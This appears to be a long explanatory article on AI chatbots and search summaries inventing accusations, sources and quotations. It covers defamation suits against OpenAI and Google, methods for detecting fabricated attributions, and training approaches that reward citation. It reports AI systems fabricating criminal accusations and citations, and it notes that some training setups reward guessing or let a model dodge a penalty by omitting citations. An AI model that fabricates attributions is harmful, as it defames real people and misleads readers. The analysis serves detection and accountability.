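The oldest of these cases began in May 2023, when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint from a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of either. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that ChatGPT added more false details when Riehl asked further questions.

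Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, sued over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) quotes the Overview for the search "wolf river electric lawsuit". It began, "According to recent news reports, Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit", and described a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says no such lawsuit existed.

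The Overview cited four web pages. Two were about a real 2022 case in which the attorney general sued other solar companies, and neither mentions Wolf River. The others were a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees for solar panels. The complaint lists many things that the article doesn't contain, but doesn't say that Wolf River is one of them, so the model may have combined an article that mentions the company with a lawsuit against its competitors. Another Overview said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022, and a third listed it among solar lenders, although it makes no loans.

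James Keene is an author whose work as an FBI informant in prison became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in 2025 an AI Overview for "Jimmy Keene net worth" stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The Overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim, according to the court ruling quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Keene had informed on a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, so the model may have confused the two men.

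The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 AI answers, which the judge lists in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). In the judge's summary, nine of them include a claim that someone had accused Starbuck. The supposed accusers include a nanny, at least eight women and an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Six of the 22 mention criminal charges, convictions or a criminal record. Starbuck alleges that the AI also made up the sources it cited. Google hasn't argued that any of the answers are true.

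A Google spokesperson said that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned errors by an earlier chatbot, Bard, and that the company had addressed those errors in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But all 22 answers date from August to October 2025. In court, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters.

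In Germany, the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond objected to an Overview that appeared when users searched for their names with the word "scam". It described the company as "known for dubious business practices", without specifying by whom. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, a court found that nobody had accused the publishers of misconduct and that the Overview had confused them with other companies.

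| Dispute | What the user asked | Did the question suggest wrongdoing? | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Google | Whether anyone had accused her of rape | Yes | Google removed Gemma from AI Studio |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | For a summary of a court filing | Not by Walters | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric and Google | "wolf river electric lawsuit" | Yes | A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026 |
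| *Starbuck v. Google* | Not stated in the ruling | Google says he provoked the answers | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | No | A judge let most of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October |
| Verlagshaus24 and Google | The company's name and "scam" | Yes | A Munich court ruled against Google in June 2026, and Google said it would appeal |

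Questions that take wrongdoing for granted can prompt invented accusations, but the cases of Walters and Keene show that neutral questions can too. The suggestion of wrongdoing may also come from the search engine. Google's autocomplete offered "scam" for the German publishers and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" for the solar company. The web address in Wolf River's complaint suggests that whoever found the first Overview typed only "wolf river" and picked the rest from a list. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches, so customers and Wolf River's own staff and lawyers may have helped to spread the false story by looking it up.

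### Why "it is alleged" is no defence

Under the *repetition rule* in defamation law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as someone who makes it. A writer who says "Varden has been accused of taking bribes" therefore generally can't avoid liability on the grounds that they didn't say she took any. If the *Gazette* printed that residents accuse Varden of taking bribes, it usually couldn't defend itself just by showing that residents had made the accusation. It would have to defend the claim that she took bribes, or find some other defence.

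Walters's side made a similar point about warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), they called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway.

The repetition rule also makes invented accusations easier to challenge in court than to fact-check. A fact-checker can't rule out every possible accuser to establish that nobody accused Varden of taking bribes. But if the law treats "accused of taking bribes" much like "took bribes", she can focus on showing that she took none.

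The rule would make it dangerous to report on trials if it had no exceptions. Many legal systems therefore have a *fair report privilege*, which protects fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings and documents even if the accusations in them are false. Some American courts also recognise a privilege for *neutral reporting*, which a federal appeals court set out in 1977 in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*. It protects accurate and disinterested reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. Other American courts have rejected this privilege.

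Neither privilege seems to cover an accusation that nobody made, because both protect accurate reports of something that happened. The fair report privilege would probably have covered the Overview if it had accurately described the 2022 lawsuit and named the companies in it, but adding Wolf River to the list made the report inaccurate. ChatGPT's summary for Riehl was also inaccurate. The court filing was real, but it didn't accuse Walters. Even if Starbuck's supposed accusers existed, the neutral reporting privilege wouldn't cover reports of most of their accusations, because "multiple women" aren't a prominent organisation. Google didn't rely on either privilege when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

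Answers that are partly true are harder to judge. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a September 2026 Overview that stated Keene received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. He did receive ten years, after pleading guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, but he says he never faced weapons charges. A fair report can contain small mistakes, so the wrong year probably wouldn't matter, but the weapons claim might.

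### Warnings and the reasonable reader

AI companies argue that people know chatbots make mistakes, and that a warning next to an answer tells them not to treat it as fact. This argument helped OpenAI defeat Walters. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read several warnings, and ChatGPT had told him it couldn't provide the information he wanted. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he also admitted he hadn't believed the answer.

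Google made a similar argument against Keene, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). Judge Thomas Durkin rejected the comparison with Walters, because an ordinary person who searches for someone's net worth wants facts and has no particular reason to doubt the answer. It also wasn't clear that the Overviews had carried a warning. Google said they always do, but Keene's lawyers reported test searches in which none appeared, and Durkin left that dispute for later.

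Google also pointed out that users could follow the link to Wikipedia and see the mistake. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the Overview is summarising verifiable facts and readers needn't look further. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the Munich court also rejected Google's argument about links, finding that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable. On this reasoning, citing a source that doesn't support an accusation strengthens the case against the company, because it makes the accusation more believable.

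The American rulings don't necessarily conflict, since Riehl had far more reason for doubt than someone using a search engine. But a general warning is a weak defence when the answers are for search users. It doesn't identify which sentences are wrong, and if it were enough, a newspaper could protect itself by printing "may contain errors" on every page. Starbuck may not have to show that anyone believed the answers about him, since Delaware law, as Judge Meghan Adams noted, doesn't require the recipient of a defamatory statement to have believed it.

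### What the company has to have known

In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out that the relevant knowledge is the company's rather than the AI's. Adams adds that a plaintiff must eventually prove that the people at the company who were responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

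Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court disagreed because no evidence showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. If general knowledge of hallucination were enough to prove fault, companies could be liable for nearly every damaging error their models make. But if a company has to foresee the exact sentence, public figures could hardly ever win a case over a model's first false statement about them.

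Starbuck and Keene rely on having told Google about the errors. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers appeared. Google objected that the complaint doesn't describe their contents. Adams let the case continue because it's at least possible that Starbuck identified the same false claims in the letters. Even if he identified some of them, someone at Google who read about invented sexual assaults wouldn't necessarily know that its AI would later invent a shooting.

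Keene's case is stronger on this point if his allegations are true. He says that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised. One of the Overviews he originally sued over stated that he was "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina". According to the amended complaint, an Overview from June 2026 contained the same words. Google may not be able to guarantee that a model will never repeat a sentence, but it could presumably stop showing Overviews for searches on Keene's name.

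Adams also wrote that inventing sources can support a finding of actual malice. This makes sense for a human writer, because someone who makes up a witness knows that the witness doesn't exist. It's much less convincing for a model, since possibly nobody at the company saw the sentence before the user did. Fabricated sources would be better evidence of malice if the company had learned about them and left the answers in place.

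A private plaintiff usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Wolf River appears to be a private business with evidence of financial losses, which makes its case considerably stronger than earlier ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the false claims. It put its total losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The January ruling was about a missed filing deadline, so the court didn't assess these figures.

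### Who publishes an invented accusation

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If a real person accused Wolf River of fraud on a review site, Google could normally link to the review without becoming liable for it. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that this protection doesn't cover AI-generated content. Their argument seems especially strong when the AI invents the accuser, because the company isn't passing on anyone else's words. An AI summary that accurately repeats a real person's false accusation is a harder case.

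The Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court found that Google's Overview combined material from several sources into an answer with its own structure and included some claims that appeared in none of those sources. The court therefore treated the Overview as more than a list of search results.

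Companies have also argued that a chatbot's reply to one user isn't a publication. OpenAI said this in *Walters*, where the judge ruled in its favour on other grounds. Google claims that Starbuck provoked the answers, which would shift some of the responsibility to the user. Google accepted, only for this stage of Starbuck's suit, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide the question.

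Adams had to decide whether Starbuck had adequately alleged that anyone else saw the answers, since a false statement that reaches only its subject isn't defamation. Starbuck pointed to his children, colleagues and two people who had asked him about accusations they had read. He also relied on output from Google's AI that put the number of users it had given false information about him at 2,843,917. Adams accepted this for now because a Delaware complaint only has to describe something possible, not probable.

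That number is very weak evidence because chatbots don't normally have access to other users' conversations, so the AI may well have invented it. Starbuck also alleges that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, but a chatbot that makes up accusers could also make up an admission of wrongdoing by its developer.

### From 22 answers to a rate

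A lawsuit can establish that a particular answer appeared on a particular date, and sometimes that a customer left because of it. Rulings early in a case establish much less, because the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Adams wrote that the opinion did not express agreement with Starbuck's allegations. Of the American rulings described here, only the one in *Walters* came after both sides had gathered evidence.

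Even if Starbuck proves that all 22 false answers appeared, this won't show how often Google's AI invents accusations, because his complaint doesn't give the total number of questions about him that the AI answered in those months. The 22 would be 44% of 50 answers, but 0.04% of 50,000.

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years. Like the published cases of invented quotations, these suits are a skewed sample, and they leave out nearly all milder fabrications. If a model writes that "observers" find Varden too friendly with developers, she is unlikely to have a case, even if the model invented the observers.

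Company records could eventually provide better numbers. If Google kept the Overviews it showed for "wolf river electric lawsuit", Wolf River's lawyers could ask for them and count how many described a lawsuit by the attorney general. That would give an error rate, but only for one search about a company already known to have this problem.

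## Methods for detecting fabricated attributions

People who doubt an attributed claim usually have only the sentence, a search engine and perhaps the pages the assistant cited. Few can ask a court for a company's records, but a careful reader can still learn a lot without them, and software can speed up some of the work.

### A checking procedure

1. **Find the source, cue and content.** If a sentence contains two attributions, separate them, because one may be real and the other invented.
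2. **Decide what to check.** If the sentence is news about someone's reputation, check whether anyone said it. If the writer is using the source as evidence, check the content too.
3. **Identify the source and the period.** Work out who would count as the source and when they could have spoken. Ignore pages that appeared after the model's answer, since they may be copies of it.
4. **Search the record.** Start with the pages the assistant cited, then try transcripts, newspaper archives and the source's own website. A living person can also be asked.
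5. **Compare the words or the meaning.** A quotation has to match word for word, while a paraphrase only has to mean the same thing.
6. **Check any quantity word.** "Some experts" needs two experts, but "most experts" needs a survey or a complete count.
7. **Give one of four verdicts.** *Found* means that the source said it, whether or not it is true. *Found but different* means that the source said something similar, or that someone else said it. *Contradicted* means that the source denies it, or that a complete record doesn't contain it. *No trace* means that the search found nothing in an incomplete record.

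The table applies these steps to a quotation from Councillor Reyes and to the vague sentence about Mayor Varden. It assumes that the council publishes full transcripts and that Port Ellery has only two news outlets, both with complete online archives.

| Step | Reyes said at the council meeting of 4 March, "She has never turned a developer away." | Critics have accused her of favouring developers, and local media reported a backlash. |
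|---|---|---|
| Source, cue and content | Reyes; "said"; the quoted words | "Critics"; "have accused"; the favouritism. "Local media"; "reported"; the backlash |
| What to check | The attribution. Planning records could settle the content separately. | Both attributions, then the favouritism if readers will treat the critics as evidence |
| Source and period | One councillor at one meeting | Anyone who has commented on Varden since she took office; two outlets over the same period |
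| Where to search | The transcript | Council minutes, letters pages and public posts; the two archives |
| Comparison | The transcript has "She has hardly ever turned a developer away." | No accusation and no story about a backlash |
| Quantity word | None about people | None, though "critics" implies at least two |
| Verdict | Found but different | Critics: no trace. Media report: contradicted |

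The small change from "hardly ever" to "never" matters because a single rejected application would prove the altered version wrong, and Reyes would look careless for something he didn't say.

The two halves of the vague sentence get different verdicts because the news archives are a closed set of documents, while nobody has a complete record of what residents have said. An attributed claim can be real even if a search finds no trace of it. In the earlier calculation, which used illustrative numbers, 48% of such claims were real.

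### Finding who is supposed to have said it

Software that checks attributions has to find them first. Researchers usually measure this with *precision*, the share of the software's answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of the right answers that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested whether language models could work out who believes what in a sentence. They used FactBank, a collection in which annotators had marked events and how certain each source was about them. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer presents it as fact that the company made the statement, but only the company vouches for the phasing out. A model's answer was correct only if the event, the source and the degree of certainty all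 matched the annotation.

The best system combined DeepSeek R1 with a smaller program trained to find events. It scored 72.0 out of 100 overall, but only 25.3 on *nested* sources, meaning the people and organisations a writer reports on. With the same help, the six other models scored between 17 and 23 on nested sources. These scores are low partly because one wrong part made the whole answer wrong. But the most common type of error was naming the wrong source, often the writer. It accounted for 123 of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow counted for the best system. A fact-checking tool with this weakness would treat "critics have accused her of favouring developers" as the writer's own accusation, and would look for evidence of favouritism instead of checking whether critics had made the accusation.

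These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The main results also don't separate named sources from unnamed ones.

Scores are much higher on simpler versions of the task. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to mark the source and the content in news sentences. The paper reports an F1 of 82.6 for the content and 71.0 for the source, or 78.6 if a partial match counts. BERT sometimes missed unusual sources, such as "the record" in "the record shows that" and "no one" in "no one is arguing". A checker that misses "no one" would skip "no one disputes that the mayor favours developers", which is a claim about everybody's views.

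For *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2023), two annotators recorded where the information in each sentence of 1,304 news articles came from, including unnamed sources such as "authorities" and sources the article never mentioned. For example, a sentence reporting a curfew must rest on an official order, even if the reporter doesn't cite one. A version of GPT-3 trained on these articles correctly identified the source, or the absence of one, for 83% of sentences. Simple rules that look for a name near a verb like "said" did much worse.

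Spangher and colleagues' method is probably a better starting point for vague claims than one that looks only for quotations, although their 83% figure combines named and unnamed sources. The method can identify "critics" as the supposed source but can't determine whether those critics exist.

### Weasel-word detectors

The detectors tested most directly on unnamed sources are among the oldest. Ganter and Strube's 2009 program learned from phrases that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as weasel words. On hand-labelled sentences, its best version had a precision of 61% and a recall of 78%. The four people who labelled the sentences agreed only partly, with a score of 0.65 on a scale like that of Krippendorff's alpha.

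The next year, Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, reported on a competition to find sentences with weasel words in Wikipedia. The winning program had a precision of 72.0% and a recall of 51.7%, for an F1 of 60.2. It would have found about 1,155 of the 2,234 such sentences in the test, along with about 450 false alarms. The best program for hedged sentences in biology papers reached an F1 of 86.4. Different types of program did best on the two tasks, and Farkas and colleagues suggest this may be because the biology sentences follow fairly simple patterns, while weasel words are more varied. By 2024, the best score on the Wikipedia sentences had risen only to 67.5, according to *''You should probably read this''* (2024).

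These scores cover words like "legendary" as well as vague attributions, because the annotators marked both. Even a perfect weasel detector couldn't detect fabrication, since an honest claim can use the same words. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) points out that nobody can verify the source of "It has been claimed that..." because the sentence doesn't identify one. Weasel detectors are therefore useful for choosing which sentences need a source, but someone still has to look for it.

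### Matching quotations

Quotations are easier to check because a program can search a document for the exact words. This *exact string matching* is fast, takes little computing power and involves no guesswork, but it can reject a genuine quotation because of a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also accepted *normalised* matches, which ignore capital letters and minor differences in symbols and formatting. In their test with medical guidelines, only 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, but another 24% matched after normalisation.

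Neither method would find Reyes's remark, because the model changed a word. *Approximate matching* allows some differences. Compare the two versions:

- **Model:** She has never turned a developer away.
- **Transcript:** She has hardly ever turned a developer away.

Three published rules for approximate matching would treat this pair differently:

- **Fragments.** *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, checks quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. Here, "turned a developer away" appears in both versions, so a search for fragments would find the passage.
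- **Edit distance.** This is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. The answer here is two, because "never" becomes "hardly" and "ever" is added. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows edits of up to 15% of the quotation's length. For seven words that permits only one edit, so this pair fails.
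- **Alignment.** If $M$ words match in order and the two versions have $T$ words in total, the similarity is $2M/T$. Here it is $2 \times 6/15$, or 0.8. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, bases its check on this kind of alignment and uses a pass mark of 0.6. A ratio of 0.8 would pass.

The choice of rule therefore decides whether Reyes's altered quotation counts as verified. Adjusting the pass mark doesn't solve the problem, because a tiny edit can reverse the meaning. Suppose Reyes had said, "I do not believe that the mayor has favoured developers over ordinary residents," and a model dropped the word "not". The resulting 12-word quotation would be one edit away from the original, with a similarity of 0.96, so it would pass both the edit-distance and alignment rules. Approximate matching is good at finding the relevant passage, but a person or a model then has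 to check whether the differences change the meaning.

*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested this division of labour on speeches in the US Congress. The official record is lightly edited, so its wording often differs from a transcript made by speech recognition. An ordinary approximate search first picked out a short passage, and a language model then looked for the quotation only there. Compared with giving the model the whole transcript, this improved accuracy on altered quotations by up to 50 percentage points and cut the cost of each correct answer by at least 87%. McCammon recommends not using a model for verbatim quotations.

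Searching for an invented quotation is a different test, because the correct result is no match. In trials with ten transcripts from 1989 to 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected absent quotations 95 to 100% of the time. That is good for one transcript, but false matches add up across a large archive. If each search has a 5% chance of a false match, searching 20 transcripts for an invented quotation has a 64% chance of producing at least one.

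McCammon's altered quotations came from software and included harmless changes such as "U.S." for "United States", so the test says little about alterations that change the meaning. Other problems would remain even if a program compared the words perfectly:

- **Translation.** If Reyes spoke Spanish and the model quoted him in English, the two versions may share no words except names. Someone has to translate the original and compare the meaning.
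- **Trimming.** Suppose Reyes said, "People claim she has never turned a developer away, and they're wrong." The words "she has never turned a developer away" match exactly, but they express the view that Reyes was rejecting.
- **Splicing.** Suppose he said, "The mayor has betrayed nobody. Her predecessor betrayed the tenants of Harbour Street." A model could write, "The mayor has betrayed ... the tenants of Harbour Street." Both fragments are genuine.

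Zhang and colleagues accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, so a misleading quotation that joined separate passages could have passed their check. This had little effect on their results, because such quotations made up only 7.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotations and at most 2.1% of any other model's. A checker that accepts ellipses should still show the reader what the model left out.

String matching can't check paraphrases or claims like "critics have accused her", because they contain no quoted words to search for. Zhang and colleagues' categories of error are a useful checklist for comparing a paraphrase with its source. A paraphrase may add details, make a recommendation stronger, extend it to more people, or turn an association into a cause.

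### Agents with instructions from fact-checkers

Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave an AI agent guidance from professional fact-checkers. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the published guidelines of AFP Fact Check, part of the news agency Agence France-Presse, into a "skill" with ten reference files. One file covers quotations, including how to find original transcripts and recognise trimming, splicing and fabrication. Others cover topics such as statistics, source credibility and what to do when there is no evidence. The agent chooses which files to read at each step.

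Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 491 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. The skill increased accuracy for all four models. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 73.9% to 76.9%. Giving the agent AFP's original guidelines instead barely helped, perhaps because they mix practical steps with broad principles.

The experiments didn't test the quotation file on its own, so the results don't show how much it contributed. They compared the full skill with no skill, with the raw guidelines, and with separate versions for searching and judging. Another test used the skill only during the search. The published accuracy figures combine all types of claims, so there is no precision or recall for quotations and no result for unnamed sources.

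One example does involve a quotation, a remark that Amy Coney Barrett allegedly made at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing about having seven children and being used to stupid questions. Without the skill, the agent found that Barrett had held up a blank notepad at the hearing, and it treated this as support for the quotation. With the skill, it separated the notepad from the remark, found no source for the wording and labelled the claim "refuted".

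The agent's "refuted" verdict matched the label in the dataset, but its evidence didn't justify that verdict. The dataset reserves "refuted" for claims that the evidence contradicts and has another label for claims without enough evidence. Under the four-verdict procedure, the agent's search supported only "no trace". A search of the complete hearing transcript could have justified "contradicted".

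Whether an agent is checking the attribution or the content can change its answer. In another example, the claim was that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. The agent with the skill found that President Buhari had given this figure in a speech, but it found no statistics for that year, so it answered that there wasn't enough evidence. If the claim had been that Buhari *said* 52%, the speech would have confirmed it.

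### Asking the model again

When a model answers from memory, there are no cited pages to search. A checker can instead run a *consistency check*, asking the same question several times in separate chats and comparing the answers. The model should usually give the same names if it has learned who criticised Varden, but the names will probably change if it is making them up.

Invented references are the best-studied case. In an early study described in Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented references combined real authors with titles that didn't exist.

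Naser asked ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for references in four academic fields. The study repeated each request three times and looked for the references in three large databases:

| How often the reference appeared | Share that matched a real publication |
|---|---|
| In one of a model's three answers | 28.6% |
| In two or three of a model's answers | 88.9% |
| From only one of the ten models | 16.5% |
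| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

Repetition is therefore a good sign that a reference exists. A single appearance is weaker evidence that a reference is fake, because Naser's matching was strict. References that narrowly missed the cut-off made up 58% of those counted as hallucinated. Another model searched the web for 75 of these near matches and confirmed 71 as real. It also found 8 real publications among 75 references with poorer matches.

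These figures suggest that about 60% of the "hallucinated" references were real publications, often with details wrong. If the same were true of the "hallucinated" references that appeared only once, about 71% of all references that appeared once would be real, rather than 28.6%. Flagging every such reference as fabricated would then have a precision of only about 29%.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found a different pattern in 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were entirely invented, and 27% mixed real and false details. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because this sample contained only citations already identified as fabricated. A search for the title would catch most of them, but 29% of the citations had working links to unrelated papers, so a checker has to confirm that the title, authors and link all belong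 to the same publication.

Naser also trained a program to recognise fabricated references from their text, without searching a database. Fabricated references had fewer authors, for example, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Given one real and one fabricated reference, the program would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious 88% of the time. For references from models it hadn't seen in training, this fell to 83% on average and 67% for Kimi-K2.5. Since the labels came from the same strict matching, the program may partly be detecting references with mistakes.

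None of this tests claims attributed to unnamed sources. Naser also asked about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. But the software searched for features such as authors' names, years and journals, so it would not have counted phrases such as "researchers have found".

### Why vague critics pass a consistency check

Suppose a model writes in a profile of Mayor Varden that critics accuse her of favouring developers. If a checker asks for a second profile, the model may well mention critics again, because it would write this about almost any mayor. Agreement between the two profiles would therefore be no evidence that the critics exist.

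The checker can instead ask the model who the critics were. If it gives five different names in five separate chats, the names are probably invented. But the critics may still be real. The model could have learned from a news story that "residents" had complained, without learning any names, and then made some up when asked.

Agreement between repeated answers doesn't prove that a name is real, because models use certain names often, as GPT-4o does with Emily and Sarah. If a model invents "Sarah Chen" 40% of the time, at least two of three answers will give that name 35% of the time. Asking a different model helps only if the two models tend to invent different names.

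The follow-up question should therefore allow "I don't know" as an answer, as in "Do you know of anyone specific who has made this accusation? It's fine if you don't." Any names that recur are leads to search for. If the model names nobody, that is a reason to remove the sentence or find a source, but it doesn't prove that Varden has no critics.

### Measuring uncertainty

Researchers can turn consistency into a number. One measure, *semantic entropy*, groups a model's answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, then

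$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times who accused Varden. Four answers name Reyes, two name the tenants' group and the other four each name someone different. The entropy is 2.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.3 if they were all different. Answers are grouped by meaning, so "Tom Reyes" and "Councillor Reyes" count as the same answer.

High entropy is a reason to distrust the names, but a vague answer can have low entropy even when it is made up. If the model answers "local residents" all ten times, the entropy is 0, even if the model has no information about any resident. Training a model to lower its entropy might therefore make its inventions vaguer instead of reducing their number.

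A method that requires less computation uses the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. An invented surname tends to have a low probability because it is often one of many that would have fitted. "Critics" is common in sentences about politicians, so it may have a high probability whether or not the model has information about any.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it internally produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these lists for sentences with real and invented names, then train a simple program called a *probe* to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, it can flag a name as probably invented while the model is writing. This avoids asking the same question ten times, but it requires access to these numbers, which users of commercial chatbots don't normally have.

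A probe of this kind may mostly detect whether a name is familiar to the model. That would help with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's five non-existent experts, but not with the invented quotation credited to Kara Swisher, whose name is well known. It could also wrongly flag a real but obscure person such as Councillor Reyes. A probe trained on names would be of little use when a claim is attributed to "critics", because that word is familiar whether or not the attribution is fabricated.

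Training a probe for vague claims would require examples in which researchers know whether the model had evidence. They could create these by giving a model two sets of articles about a fictional mayor, identical except that one includes a complaint from residents, and asking for a profile based only on the articles. Some profiles would mention critics when the articles supported this, and others when they did not. If a probe could tell these apart for mayors left out of its training, it would be detecting something closer to fabrication than to an unfamiliar name. Researchers would then have to test whether it also worked when the model answered from memory, where they can rarely be sure what its training data contained.

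## Training and instructing models to report others' views honestly

Somebody has to check an attribution to discover that it is fabricated, but developers can also train models to fabricate fewer of them. How well this is likely to work depends on how the training treats claims that nobody can confirm or refute.

### Training models to quote

The AI laboratory DeepMind built an early system of this kind, GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). It passed the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a language model. The model wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. The software restricted the quotation to text that appeared on the page, so the model couldn't invent one.

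Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported all of it. The researchers trained the model on the answers that passed, then trained a second model to predict the raters' preferences and used its scores as the reward in further training. The best versions gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 requests for an explanation. When the system answered "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80% of the questions it still answered.

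Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed further information to be convinced. An uncheckable claim therefore counted against the model as much as a false one. For example, the claim "Critics have accused her of favouring developers" would have passed only if the model could quote a page that reported the accusation.

A genuine quotation doesn't prevent every attribution error. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's advertising slogan. The raters accepted this answer as supported, but it dropped the attribution and presented the slogan as fact. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% true and informative.

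Menick and colleagues also point out that some true claims have no quotable source. For example, no US president has been an AI researcher, but probably no web page states this. A model that must quote a source will struggle to support a claim like "Nobody has accused the mayor of anything" for the same reason.

Quote-tuning, which Zhang, Marone and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable by Design* (2024), works without a search engine. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program calculates what share of each answer's 25-character strings appear word for word in Wikipedia. Training then makes the model prefer answers with a higher share. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions people typed into Google. On TruthfulQA, the proportion of its answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

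These "quotations" don't need quotation marks or a named speaker. The phrase "critics have accused her of" is 27 characters long and almost certainly appears somewhere in Wikipedia. If it does, using it would raise an answer's score no matter whom the sentence was about. The method doesn't penalize an uncheckable claim as long as its wording resembles an encyclopedia's. Training the model to quote more made it somewhat more truthful overall, but could also have taught it more of the stock phrases used in vague attributions.

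### Training models to cite

More recent work trains models to cite sources. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper that a scientific author cited in a given passage. The model searches, reads what it finds and picks one paper. It scores 1 if its choice matches the author's citation and 0 otherwise.

Every training passage has a real citation, so the model never learns to report that a claim has no source, and it would score 0 for doing so. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in ordinary tests. A model trained only this way would probably offer some source for a claim about the mayor's critics, even if no suitable one existed.

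*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical questions, is much stricter. Software scores how well the cited evidence supports each claim. If even one claim scores too low, the model loses its reward for a correct answer and receives a penalty. A claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts therefore lowers the reward as much as a false one. If the check doesn't cover sentences without citations, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving the citation out.

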